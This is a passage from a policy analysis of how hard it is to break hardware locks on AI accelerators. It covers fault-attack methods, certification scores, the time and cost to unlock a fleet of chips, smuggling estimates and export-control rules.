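Manufacturing changes can raise the cost of an attack. Smaller transistors are harder to hit individually, extra layers of wiring cover the circuits, and complex packages are harder to open without damage.

The best evidence is on transistor size, though it is old. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which lasers changed single bits or bytes on a chip with 350-nanometre features, and a 2016 experiment that changed individual bits at 90 and 45 nanometres, with some limitations at 45. AI accelerators use far smaller features. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres, or nearly 100 per square micrometre. The laser microscope in the 2020 comparison could resolve details of about one micrometre, and the professional models were no better. A spot that size would cover dozens of an H100's transistors.

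Smaller transistors should make precise laser attacks harder, but many attacks don't need such precision. A voltage fault affects the whole chip, so the size of one transistor matters much less. In a 2023 fault attack on Švenda's list of published breaks, researchers at TU Berlin extracted the full state of the security module built into AMD processors. Those processors had 7-nanometre circuits, much closer in size to an H100's than to those of the chips in the laser experiments.

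Shrinking components can even help attackers. In RowHammer, an attack discovered in 2014, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. The attack needs no physical access or special equipment. Liu and colleagues explain that denser memory is more vulnerable because its cells are closer together.

Extra wiring layers obstruct an attacker who comes in from the front of the chip. Ledger's laser attack on the RP2350 came in from the back, where usually only silicon is in the way. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put power lines on the back, which might obstruct this route, but it is unclear how much that would add to c.

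ENISA's table adds points for a difficult package only if the attack involves removing it and the maker includes it in the certified product. A package whose removal is likely to destroy the chip adds 3 points. One that takes experts in several fields and rare custom tools to remove adds 6, of which 4 are for exploitation, because the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. Those 6 points would raise a 22-point attack to 28, still below the 31 needed for AVA_VAN.5.

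Chipmaking also limits how far these costs can rise, because chipmakers need microscopes that can find defects in each new generation of chips, and attackers could use the same machines. The newest ones are expensive and hard to get, which would probably stop a small company but not a state with its own semiconductor industry.

### How certificates age

ENISA says the industry group behind its equipment table will have to revise the table from time to time as computers get faster and tools become cheaper and easier to obtain. Prices can change faster than the document is revised. Version 2, from February 2025, lists electromagnetic fault workstations only as specialised equipment, the band from €10,000 to €200,000. Its record of changes since 2023 includes clearer rules on access to information, but no new prices. Evaluators can still judge individual tools case by case.

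The effect of a price change on a score depends on the starting price. Suppose a chip scores exactly 31, and the easiest attack needs a €12,000 workstation in both phases. If the price falls to €9,000, the workstation counts as standard equipment, the score drops by 4 points to 27, and the chip no longer meets AVA_VAN.5. But a fall in the workstation's price from €190,000 to €12,000 wouldn't change the score.

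New methods can lower a score too, especially once evaluators stop awarding points for inventing them. Švenda separates entirely new attacks, which are rare, from major improvements to known ones, such as the use of machine learning. He also lists adjustments that make a known attack practical on a particular device, and flaws that better testing would have found. In the last case, the rating was too high from the start, although it appears to have gone out of date.

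Certification bodies handle these changes mainly through five-year expiry dates and regular reassessment. Buyers learn from this whether the old rating still holds, but reassessment doesn't make the product harder to attack, and a chip works the same after its certificate expires.

When the estimate for a bank card goes out of date, the remedy is fairly easy, because banks replace their cards every few years anyway. A regulator has fewer options with an accelerator. It could stop further sales, order a firmware update, or inspect the chips more often, though smugglers would ignore the last two. None of these measures changes the silicon, so a faulty sensor, a weak memory encryption circuit or a mistake in permanent boot code would stay in the chip until its owner threw it away.

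The slow pace of chip development makes this worse. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. If engineers began at the start of 2027, chips with these mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A five-year certificate issued at the first sale would expire about a year after the chips became widespread. O'Gara and colleagues argue that, with lead times like these, researchers can't wait for a problem to appear before they start work on it.

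Švenda recommends building in a security margin before there is an immediate threat, and a regulator could require one. In the examples above, AI-assisted identification removed 6 points and a cheaper workstation removed 4, so a chip would have to start at 41 to still score 31 after both changes. The regulator would need to see the score itself, because scores of 31 and 41 get the same AVA_VAN level.

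## How long would a break take, and when is delay enough?

A break that comes late enough may be worth little to the attacker, because AI accelerators lose value as newer ones come out. The time to break is the time until an attack first works plus the time to repeat it across the fleet. Money can shorten both, but it shortens the repetition far more.

### Searching for an attack and repeating it

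Much of the work of finding an attack has to happen in order. A team must build its equipment and prepare samples before it can measure anything, and each result affects what it tries next. Roche's work on EUCLEAK spanned two years, including several months when he had given up. A second researcher might not have made it faster, because they might have got stuck at the same point.

Suppose a team needs six months to prepare and then searches for 18 months on average, with the same chance of success in each month of searching. One team takes 24 months on average. If ten teams start together and work independently, the first succeeds after about 7.8 months on average. The attacker pays for 78 team-months instead of 24 and succeeds in about a third of the time. Even a hundred teams would take just over six months. Real teams would gain less, since they read the same papers and try many of the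 same ideas.

Repeating a known attack is more like factory work, in that adding workstations makes it faster. Suppose altering each chip occupies a workstation for two days. With 20 workstations and 300 working days a year, the attacker can alter 3,000 chips a year, so 100,000 chips take 33 years. With 200 workstations, they take a little over three years. The technicians do the same total amount of work either way, so the main extra cost is €18 million for the 180 additional workstations, at €100,000 each.

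The general formula for the fleet, in years, is:

(N × days per chip) / (workstations × working days per year)

Unlocking the 100,000 chips in one year would take 667 workstations, and doing it in three months would take 2,667. An attacker might struggle to find that many machines and trained operators at any price. Failures also slow the work. If one attempt in five ruins the chip, 20 workstations produce 2,400 unlocked chips a year instead of 3,000.

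Petrie's off-switch is meant to make unlocking each chip very slow. An attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip, on features smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. If a chip needed 5,000 edits at ten minutes each, one machine working day and night would take about five weeks to unlock it. Two hundred machines would unlock about 2,100 chips a year, so 100,000 chips would take about 48 years.

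A reusable software exploit removes this limit. The owner already runs the servers and can install the exploit on all of them in days, so breaking all the chips takes little longer than achieving the first success. A chip that would be safe for 48 years from an attacker with a microscope could still be broken within a week of someone finding a mistake in its firmware.

### How other fields certify time

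Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist attack. The American testing organisation UL (2009) has classes such as TL-15, for resistance to tools, and TRTL-60X6, for resistance to tools and torches on the body as well as the door. In a TL-15 test, two skilled testers have 15 minutes to open the door or make a hole of six square inches, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. They have the maker's drawings, and the clock runs only while they are using tools.

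The testers can plan for as long as they like before the 15 minutes begin, so the rating doesn't measure how long a burglar would need to think of the attack. For a governed chip, the nearest equivalent is the time needed to repeat a known attack on one more chip.

The European standard, reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), also accounts for the burglar's tools. Each tool has a coefficient, which is higher if its noise or smoke would attract attention, and a basic value for how hard it is to obtain, carry and use. Ten minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20 would count as 120 resistance units (10 × 10 + 20), the minimum for complete access to a grade III safe. That minimum ranges from 30 units for grade 0 to 1,350 for grade X.

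Noise would not matter to an owner who attacks chips in a private laboratory. A similar rating for chips would need to weight each attack method by the evidence it leaves for an inspector.

U.S. rules on storing controlled drugs set different times for covert and open attacks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* requires a safe to resist surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes and forced entry for 10. (Two people working for five minutes use ten man-minutes.) A governed chip could likewise have one rating for the time needed to alter it without leaving evidence and another for the time needed to alter it at all.

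A delay of minutes is enough for a safe because somebody may respond to an alarm. The European standard requires safes of grade III and above to have a cable hole for an alarm, or be prepared for one. According to the standard, real burglaries should also take considerably longer than the tests, because burglars may have worse tools and conditions. A governed chip may not have that extra time, because its owner can work undisturbed with better equipment than the testers had.

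Common Criteria has a much longer limit. As a general guide, ENISA considers an attack "not practical" if it would take three to five years, a range based on the life of a generation of cards.

This reasoning applies poorly to accelerators. A bank can stop accepting its old cards, but a state or smuggler can keep using old accelerators. The rule also applies to only one target at a time. An attack that takes two days per chip is clearly practical by this standard and scores only 4 points for exploitation time, even if the attacker would need 33 years to break every chip in the fleet.

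### Which deadlines does the attacker face?

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a failed network connection. If the authority stops issuing them, any chip the attacker has not yet unlocked will soon stop working. With 200 workstations, the attacker could bring back 100 chips per working day, so about 7,500 of the 100,000 would be running again after three months. Monthly licences, which Petrie considers for one type of security block, would let the attacker unlock up to 2,500 chips before the others stopped.

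An attacker can avoid most of this gap by secretly unlocking chips while the licences are still arriving, so short licences work best when combined with inspections.

**Inspections.** If each chip takes a long time to alter, inspectors also have more chances to discover the tampering before the attacker has much to gain. After six months, an attacker with 20 workstations would have altered 1,500 chips, or 1.5% of the fleet. Inspectors who examined 200 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. This assumes that the alterations are visible, which might not be true of a software exploit, and that the owner can't hide the altered chips, for instance by reporting them lost.

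If a regulator can force owners to install firmware patches by withholding licences, an attacker can exploit a flaw only until a patch is ready. Infineon had a patch for the EUCLEAK flaw ready about three months after Roche reported it. An attacker who keeps the flaw secret has longer.

### How long does an accelerator stay useful?

The last deadline is when newer chips outclass the fleet. The research group Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A fleet bought two years after its chip's release might therefore have only two years left at the frontier.

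Chips remain useful for other work after that. Amazon (2026) writes off its servers over five to six years. In January 2025 it cut the period for some of them from six years to five, citing faster technical progress, particularly in AI (*Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks the real economic life is much shorter than such schedules imply. In CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton researcher estimates it at one to three years. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry says two to three years, while Nvidia says its customers write chips off over four to six.

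Resale prices support the pessimists. Nvidia's A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 and was trading at $2,800 to $4,500 by April 2026, according to *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) by the reseller Standard Mobile Company. The chip therefore lost roughly a third of its value each year. At that rate, a six-month delay costs the attacker about 18% of a chip's value, and a three-year delay about 70%.

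Rents, however, suggest that older chips can stay valuable for years. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100, which came out in 2022, still rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, about half the price of a B200. Its rent rose by nearly 60% in the year to November, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), though some analysts thought this might reflect tight credit.

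These prices are unstable and hard to measure. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rental transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). By late November, rents were falling and sellers had unsold servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Banks and investors value the chips at less than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

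Old chips keep their value when new ones are scarce, and export controls make new ones scarce for the countries that might want to break a lock. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a four-year-old chip is worthless.

Suppose 100,000 locked chips have four useful years left. The table shows how much of that time the attacker could use, depending on the attack and whether it already works at the start.

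| Attack | Time to work through the fleet | Share of useful time, if the attack already works | Share of useful time, if the first success takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering each chip, 20 workstations | 33 years | 6% | 3% |
| Altering each chip, 200 workstations | 3.3 years | 58% | 34% |
| Reusable software exploit | Days | Almost 100% | About 75% |

The 20 workstations are a poor way to equip a data centre even if the attack is ready on the first day. The software exploit takes a year to find, and that delay is the only protection against it. The attacker loses a quarter of the fleet's useful time as a result.

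### When is a delay of months worth having?

Against a covert violator, how much delay is enough depends on how often inspectors visit. If an attack leaves permanent evidence, its duration matters little, because inspectors can find the evidence at their next visit. Delay matters if the attacker can repair the damage. If inspectors come every six months, they have little chance of noticing an attack that opens and restores an enclosure in two weeks, but they would arrive during one that takes seven months. Surprise visits would make shorter delays useful.

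An open violator doesn't care about leaving evidence, so the delay has to be longer than the time other countries need to notice and respond. If they notice within a week and need four months to agree on sanctions, a break that takes six weeks is finished before they act. If the break takes a year and unlocks chips at a steady rate, about 65% of the fleet is still locked when the sanctions begin.

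Other countries can't count on the time to the first successful break as part of that delay, because a state can develop its attack in secret on a few chips, years before it leaves a treaty. It can then start breaking the rest of its fleet as soon as it leaves. In that case, the warning time is only the time needed to repeat the attack across the fleet, which is close to zero for a software exploit.

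A delay of months is also nearly useless against attackers with certain goals. A thief may still want stolen model weights half a year later, and a state that needs only 1,000 chips could have them in four months with 20 workstations. Delay doesn't help much either if other countries have no response ready. But if a state wants 100,000 chips to train a model before its rivals do, a six-month delay could make the effort pointless.

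The self-disabling enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose only has to resist an attack until it senses the tampering and ruins the accelerator, which might take seconds. If a state learned to bypass the sensors, the chips would survive, and the delay would again depend on how many enclosures its technicians could open in a day.

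## How does the cost of tampering compare with the value of the compute?

An attack pays when the attacker's gain on the whole fleet exceeds the cost of the first break. Each unlocked chip is worth V and costs c to unlock, so the condition is:

N(V − c) > F

In the earlier example, F was $200 million and c was $3,000. If V is $15,000, the attacker gains $12,000 on each chip and breaks even at about 16,700 chips. The table changes one term at a time:

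| Change | Fleet needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 16,700 |
| F doubles to $400 million | 33,300 |
| c rises to $9,000 | 33,300 |
| c rises to $15,000 | The attack never pays |
| V rises to $30,000 | 7,400 |
| V falls to $5,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling F doubles the fleet that the attacker needs, but an attacker with enough chips can still profit. Once c reaches V, the attacker gains nothing on any chip, so a larger fleet doesn't help.

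With c at $3,000 and V at $15,000, F would have to be at least $120 million to make an attack on 10,000 chips unprofitable, $1.2 billion for 100,000 chips, and $12 billion for a million. The figure for 100,000 chips exceeds the $1 billion budget of RAND's highest attacker tier. F was $11.4 million in the earlier example of a state laboratory that broke a chip rated AVA_VAN.5, so that attack would break even at 950 chips.

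Whoever pays F doesn't have to own the chips. Team Xecuter sold its Nintendo Switch kit to people who owned consoles, and a gang could sell an unlocking service to smugglers in the same way. If the gang spent $200 million on the first break and charged $12,000 per chip, it would earn $9,000 per chip after paying c, and would recover the $200 million after unlocking about 22,200 chips. Its customers would still be $3,000 better off per chip.

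### Why V is not the price of a chip

Suppose a buyer can get a locked accelerator for $30,000, or an unlocked one of the same model from a smuggler for $45,000. Unlocking the first chip saves $15,000, so V is half that chip's price. If the buyer could instead rent the same compute abroad for a total of $35,000, V would be only $5,000.

An attacker may already own locked chips whose licences have stopped and that nobody will buy. The $30,000 is then lost whether or not the attack goes ahead, so V is the full $35,000 that renting would cost, and the attack breaks even at 6,250 chips. A state that has just left a treaty might be in this position, but a smuggler still choosing what to buy would not.

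### What smugglers charge

Smuggled chips are a useful benchmark because buyers can use them without breaking a usage licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests they may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, a premium of $15,000 to $30,000 on a $30,000 chip. It lists both prices for two reported dealers. One handled about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the maker's price and $103 million on resale, a premium of about $26,500 per chip. The other handled 4,800 chips worth $180 million at the maker's price and $230 million on resale, a premium of about $10,400 per chip.

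Premiums in late 2026 could be far higher. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million for a server with the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. That is five to six times the American price, which must be about $570,000 to $680,000. These servers normally hold eight accelerators, so each accelerator costs up to $425,000 in China, compared with $71,000 to $85,000 in the United States.

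For a Chinese buyer who could get a locked B300 at the American price and had no cheaper alternative, V could reach about $350,000. With F and c unchanged, the attack would break even at fewer than 600 chips.

That is an upper limit, because the $3.4 million is the highest asking price and an attacker who put 100,000 unlocked B300s on the market would drive the price down.

Older chips have become expensive in China too. The price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled there to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). With eight accelerators per server, that is about $10,000 per A100, compared with $2,800 to $4,500 elsewhere in April. Stricter enforcement against smuggling therefore has the side effect of raising V and making tampering more attractive.

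### How many chips do smugglers supply?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 probably comes from this estimate. The chips have as much computing power as about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from public allegations of smuggling, which cover chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling investigators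 have missed. The total is much smaller if 80% of smuggling has come to light than if 10% has.

Earlier, weaker evidence comes from CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' reported stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Most of the largest known cases are still allegations:

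| Case | Chips | Value at maker's prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion | US indictment |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 50,000 | About $1.7 billion | Press investigation |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | $250 million | Allegation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Not given | Plea deal |

The Supermicro indictment alleges that most of the servers in the scheme ended up in China, but it gives a specific figure for only some of those, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 accelerators the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites.

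Only the two largest cases involve more than 16,700 chips, so a typical smuggling ring could not recover the cost of a $200 million first break by itself. A gang selling an unlocking service to all the rings might recover it, since 22,200 chips is less than 5% of the estimated total.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of all AI compute worldwide. Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, is therefore defensible for the world as a whole, but not for China.

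If every new accelerator had a lock, this alternative would gradually disappear, because smugglers would be selling locked chips too and the unlocked ones would be getting older. Today's premiums may therefore understate V under a governance scheme that covered the whole market.

### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies have also been able to use advanced chips without importing them. According to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), they dominate the market for rented AI compute in Southeast Asia. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026, down from $7.72 at the end of October but well above the price a year earlier, $4.55 (The Business Times, *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, 2026).

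Renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour costs about $63,000 for a year of continuous use, so the $425,000 that a smuggled one might cost would pay for almost seven years of rental. A company that could still rent at that rate would have little reason to pay so much, unless it needed the chip inside China.

A buyer who needs a B300 for two years and can get a locked one for $75,000 would spend about $92,500 in total to own it, if power and upkeep cost $1 an hour. Renting one for the same period would cost $126,000, so V is about $33,000, ignoring the chip's resale value. At the previous year's rent, two years would have cost only about $80,000, and the lock would not have been worth breaking even if the attack were free.

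The United States has restricted this alternative. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already provide such compute have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

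The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked data centres.

For a Chinese developer that needs thousands of accelerators and can no longer rent them, the cost of the next-cheapest alternative determines V. If that alternative is a smuggled B300, V in the example rises from $33,000 to as much as $350,000, and the break-even fleet falls from about 6,700 chips to fewer than 600. Tang and Tran (2026) had warned in February, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, that restricting cloud access could push companies towards buying hardware and smuggling.

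Some renting will continue. A company that needs a few hundred accelerators can stay under the threshold, and Tang and Tran note that customers can sometimes split a large job across many small rentals.

The rule has also left some chips without their intended customers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relayed reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Asian data centres are also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers. V may therefore rise for large Chinese developers while compute becomes cheaper for everyone else. If some of the surplus chips reach China illegally, the premium there could fall again.

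### Chinese chips and legal imports

A buyer can also use chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as buggy and poorly documented, and says that export controls on chipmaking equipment make the chips more expensive to produce at scale. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, although they could train models on domestic ones at a higher cost.

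The cost of tampering and the value of the compute have to be compared per unit of compute. Suppose three domestic chips at $15,000 each do the work of one locked accelerator, and together need $10,000 of extra electricity and engineering. The domestic chips then cost $55,000 in total. If the locked accelerator costs $40,000, V, the saving from using it instead before paying for tampering, is $15,000.

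The other possibility is to import chips legally. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell China the H200, which is less advanced than the B300. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the licences could allow sales of just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators China was expected to make in 2026. But Beijing has reportedly limited imports and sometimes required buyers to purchase domestic chips as well. By September Nvidia had sent chips to China on tightly controlled terms, after months with almost no market share there (Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*).

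Each of these alternatives reduces V if enough of it is available. A government could therefore weaken the incentive to break locks on the best chips by selling more of the second-best ones, but this would give the buyer more of the compute that the controls were meant to deny it.

### Bank cards and transit passes

The highest Common Criteria ratings were developed largely for smartcards, which usually protect things worth much less. Suppose a thief could take $1,000 from a bank card before the bank blocked it, or $100 worth of travel from a transit pass. An unlocked chip with a V of $15,000 is worth about 15 times as much as the card and 150 times as much as the pass. With a V of $350,000, it is worth about 350 times as much as the card and 3,500 times as much as the pass.

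The difference is much larger for a fleet. If unlocking a governed chip is worth $15,000, unlocking 100,000 of them would be worth $1.5 billion, roughly a million times the value of one card and ten million times the value of one pass.

The gap in value is smaller if the cards share a key. Breaking a system with a million transit passes could be worth $100 million, about one order of magnitude less than the chips. EchoStar's lawyers claimed $900 million in lost revenue from pay-TV piracy, which is closer still. Pay-TV piracy is therefore probably a better guide than bank-card fraud to the attackers that governed chips would face.

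### What else the attacker pays

The basic condition leaves out downtime and the risk of getting caught. A fuller version is:

N(V − c − d) > F + pL

Here *d* is the value of the computing time lost on each chip, *p* is the probability of exposure, and *L* is what exposure would cost.

c already includes lost chips, but how much to count for each one depends on the attacker. In the earlier example, one attempt in five ruined a $30,000 chip, which raised c to $8,750. That figure is correct for a smuggler who has to buy a replacement. But if a state's licences have stopped, its locked chips are useless until it unlocks them, so when it ruins one, it loses only the chance to unlock that chip. Its c is just the $1,250 of labour and machine time, although it ends up with 80,000 working chips from a fleet of 100,000.

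Downtime costs little if the chips keep working until their turn comes. Two days on a workbench cost about $345 at the November rent for a B300. But a chip that sits idle for six months before its turn loses about $31,500 worth of computing time, on top of any depreciation. An attacker with few workstations could therefore lose more while chips wait than from the attack itself.

Detection is the hardest cost to estimate, partly because breaking the chip doesn't remove every way of getting caught. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as checks that don't rely on the chip. They consider it unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. An attack that needs hundreds of technicians is therefore riskier than a software exploit that three people can install.

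The researcher Tavenner interviewed expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says the amount is unknowable. The same is true of usage licences until someone measures F and c.

### What would a state pay for a lead in AI?

Market prices reflect what compute is worth to companies, and a state may value it far more. Suppose a government thinks that training a powerful model before its rivals do is worth $10 billion, and it needs 100,000 more accelerators to do so. If it has no other way to get them, V is $100,000 per chip, and the attack is worthwhile for any F below $9.7 billion. V could be higher if the state suspects its rivals of breaking the rules, since Baker and colleagues point out that a state which follows the rules while others don't could end up at a strategic disadvantage.

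But strategic value matters only if the alternatives are scarce. If the same government could smuggle in 100,000 unlocked accelerators for an extra $15,000 each, it would have no reason to pay more than that per chip to break the locks. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips in 2025. At that rate, they could deliver 100,000 in a little over four months if the government outbid every other customer, but a million would take more than three and a half years. A state that needs a million chips soon is therefore most likely to pay far above the market price for a break.

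The gain may also be all or nothing. If a training run needs 100,000 accelerators, unlocking the first 10,000 may achieve very little, so a slow or unreliable attack is less attractive.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips matter less than US policy assumes, because developers can also make progress with more efficient algorithms. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. If efficiency gains reduce the need for chips, V should fall. Prices since the article appeared in April 2026 suggest the opposite. Buyers have paid three times as much for five-year-old A100 servers, which they probably would not have done if better algorithms had left them with spare compute.

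#### What exposure could cost

A state might also decide against an attack because it would lose future supply if caught. In the original example, unlocking 100,000 chips brings a net gain of $1 billion. Suppose the state also buys 200,000 accelerators a year legally, and exposure would force it to pay $15,000 more for each one over the next three years. L is then $9 billion, and the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 11%.

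The threat is credible. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or export bans on the companies involved. Supplies can also stop quickly. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments (Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*).

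This deterrent works best on countries that legally buy many advanced chips, such as Singapore or Malaysia. It is weaker against China, which has little legal supply of the best chips left to lose and has been limiting its own imports of the H200.

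## What level of tamper resistance has been proposed for AI chips?

Researchers have proposed several levels of tamper resistance for governed chips, but none sets a minimum for F, c or the time to break. Petrie comes closest, because he assumes an attacker with $1 billion.

CNAS's report and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al.) both date from January 2024. The RAND paper considers whether such mechanisms could justify exempting some chips from export controls. Later that year, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne et al.) proposed sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a processor that monitors it. Petrie and Aarne developed the idea further in 2025.

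| Proposal | Attacker assumed | Target | Main mechanism | Could someone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2024) | Owners who are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial | Tamper-evident first, tamper-proof later | A hardened security module on every chip | Yes, once someone sets a pass mark |
| Kulp and colleagues (2024) | Someone with the chip in hand | Each defence adds some cost | Licences that the chip's security features check | Not without a figure |
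| Petrie and colleagues (2024) | Anyone, including states | Ideally unbreakable, otherwise too costly per device | Sealed enclosure that disables the accelerator | Only the cost target |
| Petrie and Aarne (2025) | Cheating companies, thieves and states | Costs most actors more than they gain | Sealed enclosure plus outside checks | Yes, with values for F, c and V |
| Petrie (2025) | A secret $1 billion project, ideally also a state | No unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips | Thousands of security blocks | Partly, on a test chip |
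| Ansari (2026) | Companies, non-state groups and states | Costlier than compliance, or detectable if the attacker is a state | Hardware defences plus inspections | Yes, most easily for detection |

### Hardening chips in stages

CNAS proposes starting with a firmware update that adds a simple usage licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution where smuggling is likely. Tamper-evident chips would come next and could be enough where inspectors can occasionally check the hardware. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections matter less. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, but its executive summary gives no figure for how long the finished defences should hold.

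CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to tie export licences to a chip's security features, so that chipmakers can sell to riskier destinations as those features improve. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run red teams and bounties, perhaps starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. These tests could measure the cost of breaking a chip, but someone would still have to decide how hard a chip must be to break to qualify for a given destination. For example, the department might allow exports to a risky country only if a team with $5 million had tried for a year and failed to unlock ten chips.

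Kulp and colleagues describe offline licensing, a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. According to Ansari, they compare the scheme with Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock features already built into their processors.

They also point out that the H100's security features were meant for cloud servers with several customers and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari describes such protections as making circumvention "incrementally more costly" but not fully preventing it. That description fits almost any chip, since almost any obstacle adds some cost. Kulp and colleagues call for more research on whether governance mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's hands.

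### An enclosure that costs too much to defeat

The 2024 enclosure proposal was more ambitious. Petrie and colleagues wanted chips to withstand tampering by states, ideally by making attacks technically infeasible. Their "somewhat easier goal" was to make circumvention too expensive per device to be worthwhile. That goal is a target for c, though they didn't give a number.

In August 2024 Petrie and Aarne thought it unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025 they thought states probably could, though they cited no new test.

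Petrie and colleagues suggest that a modified version of FIPS 140-3 Level 4 might be useful for checking finished devices. None of the other proposals comes as close to naming a certificate. The standard would need large changes because its existing tests don't measure an attacker's costs. Petrie and colleagues also list how to assess the security of finished designs as an open research question.

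Two other uncertainties in their design affect c directly:

- **Repairing a disabled chip.** The authors ask whether an automated ion-beam machine could quickly repair the antifuses that disable the accelerator. If it could, an attacker who triggered the sensors would pay for a repair instead of losing the accelerator.
- **Stealing chips before assembly.** If the monitoring processor is a separate part, someone in the supply chain could take accelerators before anyone fits it. These chips would need no unlocking at all. The designers could prevent this by pairing each accelerator cryptographically with one processor, so that it won't run without it.

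Petrie and Aarne want the system to be secure against non-invasive attacks, because those can spread across many chips, but only resistant to invasive attacks.

Their overall test is that circumvention should cost more than it gains "most actors in most circumstances". Anyone who knew F, c and V could check this with the break-even condition. But a lock could pass this test and still fail to deter the actor that matters most. Suppose 99 smuggling rings have 5,000 chips each and one state has a million, with F at $200 million, c at $3,000 and V at $15,000. None of the rings could profit from an attack on its own chips, so the lock would deter 99 of the 100 possible attackers. The state, however, would gain $11.8 billion, and a treaty meant mainly to restrain that state would have failed.

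Partly for this reason, Petrie and Aarne would combine the hardware with intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

The paper estimates that an outside organisation could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. The first project would be a tamper-evident enclosure, which the paper estimates engineers could adapt from existing methods in two to ten person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $0.6 million to $3 million. The paper also calls for red-team testing of the design, which could easily cost as much as the engineering, since ten specialists for a year would also cost $3 million. Defending against a state that attacks openly might need a separate project.

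They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still classified the design as needing research and development before it can be used.

### Different targets for companies and states

Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, for example by exploiting weak firmware checks or mistakes in how a chip validates licences. Existing security features can in principle deal with these attacks. Well-resourced groups in countries with lax enforcement could also attack selected chips physically.

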